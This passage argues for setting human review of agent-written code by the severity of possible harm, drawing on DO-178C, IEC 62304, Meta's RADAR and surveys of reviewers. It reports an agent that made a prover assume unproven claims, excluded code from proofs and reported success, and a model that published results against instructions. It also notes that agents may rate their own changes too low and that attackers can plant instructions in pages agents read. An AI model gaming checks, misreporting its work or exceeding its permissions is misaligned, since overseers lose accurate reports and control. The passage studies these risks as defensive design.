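These rules work like a severity rating with two tiers, one strict and one for everything else. They are easy to apply, but a dangerous component that nobody has listed falls into the lenient tier. The pharmacy's number parser, for example, would probably not be on anyone's list of sensitive files. IEC 62304, by contrast, puts unclassified software in the strictest class.

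### Why one-fiftieth does not prove that the reviews are safe

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them at one-third the rate. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference, according to the researchers' statistical tests.

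Selection could explain much of the difference, though. RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause incidents, so they should cause fewer even with worse reviewers.

A risk score alone can separate changes into groups with very different incident rates, even before anyone reviews them. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would cause incidents at six times the average rate and the others at 0.44 times the average, a thirteenfold difference. If the safest half of all changes contained 2% of the incidents, its incident rate would be about one-fiftieth of the other half's. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and changes that its language model rates poorly, which should widen the gap further.

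RADAR's rates also look better because they count all the changes it reviewed, including the 203,570 it did not merge. A change that nobody merges cannot cause an incident. If none of those 203,570 changes were ever merged, the incident rate among merged changes would be 1.6 times higher, or about one thirty-first of the rate elsewhere, and the revert rate would be just over half the rate elsewhere. The true correction is probably smaller, because people will have reviewed and merged some of the changes RADAR turned down.

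Meta also relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and the researchers write that safety did not suffer. Readers cannot check this because the paper gives one incident rate for the whole period, not separate rates before and after the threshold moved. The paper also gives the median time to close a change as "over 330%" lower under RADAR, which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100%. This probably means that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

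Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They also warn that some faults never become incidents, because developers fix them quietly.

The result is still useful to Meta. Human review before merging could have prevented, at most, the incidents that these changes caused. If there were very few, review would have helped little, at least with recorded incidents. The paper does not give the number, but if other changes caused one incident per 1,000, RADAR's 535,290 would have caused about 11. Experts at Meta examined every incident, and a footnote seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is more direct evidence than the ratio, although the experts may have been biased by hindsight and by working for the company that built the system.

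A randomised trial would settle more. Meta could take changes that pass every stage and send a random half to human reviewers anyway. Suppose these changes cause one incident per 10,000 without human review and half as many with it. With 200,000 changes in each group, Meta would expect about 20 incidents against 10, and chance variation could easily hide the difference. With a million in each group, it would expect a clearer difference of 100 against 50. At RADAR's peak of 25,000 changes a day, collecting two million would take 80 days. But at five minutes per review, the human half would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 people working for a year, which is a lot of work for changes that are probably harmless. Meta could get an earlier answer by comparing reverts, which are presumably more common.

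Even this trial would count a canteen outage and a privacy leak equally.

### Ranking by likelihood or by severity

Suppose one change has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000 units, and another has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 10. The unit could be a thousand pounds or an hour of lost work.

| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure | 0.1% | 5% |
| Loss if it fails | 10,000 | 10 |
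| Average loss | 10 | 0.5 |

A risk score that predicts incidents puts B first, because B is 50 times as likely to fail. Ranking by severity puts A first, because its failure would be 1,000 times as bad. Ranking by average loss, which takes both into account, also puts A first, because A's average loss is 20 times B's.

Suppose a team has ten changes like A and ten like B but has time to review only ten of them, and each review catches 70% of failures.

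| Which changes the team reviews | Expected failures | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 105 |
| The ten like B, ranked by likelihood | 0.16 | 101.5 |
| The ten like A, ranked by severity | 0.503 | 35 |

Reviewing by likelihood prevents about two-thirds of the failures but hardly any of the loss, most of which would be prevented by reviewing by severity. A company that judges its policy by counting incidents would therefore choose to review by likelihood, which is the worse policy. Its records would support that choice for years, because a failure like A would occur only about once in 1,000 such changes.

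Ranking by severity alone can also lead a team to spend hours on harmless edits to dangerous components. If an edit to the dosage checker only corrects a spelling mistake, its chance of causing the 10,000-unit loss might be one in a million, which would make its average loss 0.01. Change B deserves more of the reviewer's time.

In principle, the team should rank changes by average loss, but small probabilities of disaster are hard to estimate. A model can learn to recognize ordinary incidents from thousands of examples, while a company may have had only two or three disasters, or none. With so few examples, the model cannot distinguish a 0.1% chance of disaster from a 0.001% chance, a difference that changes the average loss a hundredfold. Aviation engineers have the same problem with coding errors, so they set the software level by the severity of a possible failure.

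Severity is easier to estimate in advance than likelihood, but likelihood scores work reasonably well for common failures, so a team can use each where it works better. In the table below, the row would be the highest severity rating of anything the change can affect, and the column would be the change's risk score. The cut-offs are examples loosely based on Meta's.

| Highest rating within reach | Safest 5% of changes | Next 45% | Riskiest half |
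|---|---|---|---|
| High | One person reviews | One person reviews | Two people review |
| Medium | Automated review | One person reviews | One person reviews |
| Low | Automated review | Automated review | One person reviews |

A good score can reduce the checking a change needs within its row, but it cannot move the change to another row. The edit to the pharmacy's parser would probably get an excellent score because it is one line long and passes its tests. It would still be in the top row because it could affect the dosage checker, and a person would have to check what other code reads numbers with commas.

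## The argument from avionics and medical devices to agent-written code, premise by premise

A team that decides how many people review a change by the harm it could do is borrowing from aviation and medicine. The case for doing so with agent-written code has five premises:

1. Teams know what harm a component can do before anyone changes it.
2. Faults in low-rated components cannot damage high-rated ones.
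3. Checking is scarce, so it should go where the harm would be greatest.
4. People rate components honestly, and someone outside the team checks the ratings.
5. The author of a change makes mistakes but takes no harmful actions of its own.

If all five are true, teams should check agent-written changes in proportion to the harm they could do.

The argument is most convincing when it assumes only that reviewers find some faults and that a fault in a dosage checker does far more harm than one in a log viewer. It doesn't depend on software levels matching failure rates or on MC/DC preventing crashes. Aviation regulators already reason this way about cost when they accept less strictly checked software in small aeroplanes.

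The argument also applies to coding agents because a severity rating doesn't depend on who wrote the code. A team's figures on an agent's error rate go out of date whenever the supplier replaces the model, but a tenfold overdose stays just as dangerous. Zietsman makes a similar argument about documents that govern AI systems, such as a file of instructions for an agent. He accepts that DO-178C's requirements don't work for the AI system itself, whose behavior varies, but the document stays the same until someone edits it, so people can check it whatever the agent does. People can check a list of severity ratings in the same way.

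### Knowing the harm and containing it

Aviation engineers can usually predict the harm from a failure because each function has a fixed use, although Boeing misjudged the harm MCAS could cause. Ordinary software teams seldom have a hazard analysis, and other people may use a component in ways its developers never hear about.

A rough rating is better than none, and a small team can produce one in a day. Keeping it up to date is harder, and aviation's rules for qualified tools suggest how. Under DO-330, as Zietsman describes it, a company that moves a tool to a new environment must show that the environment is equivalent, or the qualification no longer holds. Ratings could lapse in the same way. When a component gets a new user or a new source of data, the team would treat it as high until someone looks at the new use.

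Avionics developers must prove that a fault in one partition cannot disturb another. A web service can get some of that protection by using separate accounts, databases and machines. But faults can still spread through shared data and shared code, as when a change to the pharmacy's number parser, made to fix payments, raised the dosage checker's limit tenfold.

A team doesn't have to separate its components completely if it rates each change by everything the change could affect. When the team doesn't know what a change could affect, it can give components that share a database or library the same rating until someone has tested that a fault in one leaves the other working. Many components would start with a high rating, which gives the team a reason to separate them.

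### Is checking still scarce?

Reviewers fell behind the volume of changes at the company that He and colleagues studied, but it is less clear whether the same happened in open source. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person reviewed fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. Some of the reviews may be brief, since agent-written pull requests attracted less discussion. The researchers also warn that such trends can reverse under different but equally reasonable choices of analysis.

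A more basic objection is that agents could make the checking itself take much less effort. If an agent can write thorough tests and mathematical proofs for every component overnight, there seems to be no reason to give the log viewer fewer of them than the dosage checker. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) argues that people would then have to read only a precise specification of what the program must do, perhaps 25 lines long, and not the code. A small, trusted program would check the proof that the code meets the specification.

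Some evidence suggests that the cost can fall this far. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, and proved 49,280 separate claims about it. One encryption component took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable one. That is a ratio of about 40, or closer to 20 after counting time spent on review and on preparing the agent's instructions. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on a single component.

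For most of this software, the proofs showed that the program would not make errors such as reading outside its memory, but not that it computed the right result. In one component, an agent swapped two fields in the derivation of an encryption key. Every proof passed because nobody had stated the order of the fields as something to prove, and the opening exchange with another computer seemed to work. A test against OpenSSH, an independently written program, exposed the error when the first encrypted message failed. Another component was correct for its smallest setting but wrong for the larger ones, an error that only the official test values revealed.

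Proof therefore shifts reviewers' effort from reading code to judging specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which sets agents 581 specification-writing tasks taken from programming contests, calls this the new bottleneck. *Specula* (2026) reports that agents often use textbook rules even where a real system deliberately departs from them. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), a report on a roundtable discussion, describes judging whether a specification captures the user's intent as the lasting human skill.

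Other checks remain scarce too. Philipp could test against OpenSSH because it already existed, but the pharmacy probably has no second dosage checker to compare with its own. Someone also has to find out whether a busy pharmacist notices the warning, and someone has to accept the remaining risk.

Whether these tasks justify tiers depends on how long they take. The average developer at He and colleagues' company opened 44.3 pull requests a month. If each one came with a new specification that someone could judge in five minutes, the work would take under four hours a month per developer, and the team could do without tiers. At half an hour each, it would take 22 hours, more than half a working week.

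Reviewers already report a heavier workload. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. About 78% said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. One objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The table shows how many would probably accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks.

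| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behavior | 52% | 20% |
| Making code faster | 23% | 12% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

These reviewers already sort changes by consequence, since hardly any of them would rely on automated checks alone for security code, whoever wrote it. The gap between the columns probably overstates how differently they treat human-written and AI-written code, because the researchers always asked about human-written code first and put more emphasis on explanation when they asked about AI-written code. The answers are also opinions from volunteers, who may not review code the way they say they do.

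The gap is biggest for reorganised code. Low-effort checking could also help most there, because the old version can serve as the specification and a tool can compare the new version with it.

The premise still holds if teams apply it only to the checks that take a lot of human effort. A team would run the same tests, code analysis and, where possible, proofs on every change, including changes to the log viewer. It would then divide people's time by severity and spend most of it on the specifications and realistic trials of dangerous components.

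The developer who started the agent can take on some of the work before a reviewer sees the change. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents for one rule they would change in their teams. In a third of the 171 usable answers, respondents asked for evidence suited to the kind of change, such as a plan for undoing a database update. In about 15%, they asked for risky changes to go to the people responsible for that area.

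### Who rates the code, and who checks the rating

An aircraft manufacturer must show a regulator its safety assessment before the aircraft can carry passengers. For many medical devices in the EU, a notified body can question the software's safety class. The regulator or notified body can withhold approval, so a manufacturer that rates its software too low risks a delay that costs more than the checking it skipped.

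A team that rates its own code runs no such risk. Suppose the pharmacy wants to release a feature on Friday. A high rating would require two reviewers and delay the release until Tuesday, while a medium rating would let it go out on time. Any harm would come months later, perhaps to customers the team never meets. A developer in a hurry can choose the medium rating without lying, just by finding the milder of two plausible outcomes more convincing.

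Outside checks in aviation are weaker than they sound, because the FAA delegates some of its oversight to employees of the manufacturer. In a letter quoted by Stars and Stripes (2021), an FAA manager wrote that Boeing's arrangement for these employees left "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence". According to Bloomberg, about one in three respondents to an internal Boeing survey in 2016 felt potential undue pressure from managers over safety approvals. The survey covered staff on several airliners and was not specific to the 737 MAX. In a later survey, also commissioned by Boeing and described in Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, many of the delegated employees still felt pressure, but concerns seemed to be lessening.

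MCAS is the best-documented case of a rating that was probably too low. An audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2021) found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. One reason, according to The Columbian's report on the audit, was that the FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier models. Boeing did not name MCAS, so the agency did not focus on it.

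The MCAS case does not show that Boeing cheated on the rating, since its assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance. There seems to be no public count of how often manufacturers rate aircraft functions or medical software too low, so nobody can say how unusual MCAS was. The evidence for medical software is mostly indirect, such as Kaestner's remark that some manufacturers misused the route for older products.

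An imperfect outside check may be much better than none, and an ordinary company can set one up cheaply. Somebody who does not share the team's deadline could review a random sample of its low ratings every few months. If one in ten low ratings is wrong, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one mistake. The checker needs the authority to raise a rating and hold up a release. The team could raise its own ratings but would need the checker's agreement to lower one.

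### When the agent proposes the rating

A team with hundreds of changes a day will be tempted to let the agent rate them too. Many agent-written changes already get little independent review. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones similarly lacked independent review. If the agent also proposed the rating, one developer and one model could write, rate and approve a change with no one else involved.

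There is little direct evidence on whether agents rate their own changes too low. The closest is Philipp's report of an agent that could not prove some claims, told the proof tool to assume them, and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the agent's instructions now forbid this. The agent later did something similar, excluding parts of the code from the proof. An agent whose task is to get a change merged might likewise rate the change too low to get it through.

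Letting an agent declare which of its own changes matter would also repeat the FAA's mistake with MCAS, and would let through changes like the parser edit, which looked like a payment fix.

An agent has some advantages as a rater, since it can read every program that uses a component and won't rush to finish work. A team can use these strengths by letting the agent raise a rating but never lower one. A separate tool should use the code and data to determine what the change can affect, without relying on the agent's description. The team can also test the agent's ratings on old changes that caused harm, as it would test a reviewing model on old bugs. Asking a second model to confirm the ratings helps less than it may seem, because models share many errors.

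### What an agent does while it writes code

DO-178C and IEC 62304 deal with the mistakes that authors leave in software. Only the finished program can hurt a passenger, not the act of writing it, and the developers check the program before anyone installs it in an aircraft.

A coding agent also runs commands, uses passwords and sends data over networks, and these actions take effect before anyone reviews the code. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model in limited internal use posted results publicly after being told to share them only inside the company. This was one of several incidents that led OpenAI to pause access to the model.

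A rating of the code does not cover actions like this, because their harm depends on what the agent can access. Suppose an agent changing the colour of a button in the pharmacy's recommendation widget has a password for the customer database. It could delete or leak every customer's records without submitting any code, and the reviewer would later see only a harmless one-line change.

People can misuse passwords too, and companies handle that with access rules and supervision, not software assurance levels. So the scheme for rating code can stay as it is, as long as the team also rates each working session by the worst thing the agent could do with its access.

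| Task | Rating of the code | Rating of the session |
|---|---|---|
| Change a button's colour in an isolated copy of the website | Low | Low |
| Change a button's colour with a password for the customer database | Low | High |
| Correct the dosage formula in an isolated copy of the website | High | Low |

The code's rating determines how carefully people review the change. The session's rating determines how closely they monitor the agent and which actions, such as deleting data or publishing anything, need a person's approval first. Removing a password is usually easier than supervising an agent that has it. The limits must also be outside the agent's control, just as a timer must be out of reach of the program it is meant to stop, so written instructions alone are not enough.

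### Deliberate attacks

Severity ratings also assume that failures are accidents. Suppose the pharmacy's dosage checker misses one dangerous dose in 1,000, and an independent limit on the dispensing machine also fails one time in 1,000. Both would fail on about one dangerous dose in a million. That figure doesn't hold if someone steals an administrator's password and switches both off.

An attacker can also choose which component to target. Accidental faults turn up in all components, and those in low-rated ones mostly do little harm, so a team can check those components lightly. An attacker who knows about the tiers would put malicious code where nobody reads it, then use that component to get at others. A system that merges low-risk changes without human review, as Meta's RADAR does, gives an attacker a reason to make a change look routine. Coding agents add another way in, because they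 read bug reports, web pages and public libraries, where an attacker may have planted instructions.

The severity ratings are still a good guide to what an attacker could damage most. But the team has to rate each component again, assuming an attacker controls it. The pharmacy's log viewer can hardly injure anyone by accident, but an attacker who controlled it could read which medicines every customer takes. The team could keep the two ratings separate, just as medicine has a separate security standard, IEC 81001-5-1.

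Reviewing some low-rated changes at random also helps, because an attacker can no longer count on any change going unread. If people read 5% of these changes and an attack needs ten of them, there is about a 40% chance that someone reads at least one. The reader would still have to recognise the attack, which is harder than spotting a mistake because the author has tried to hide it.
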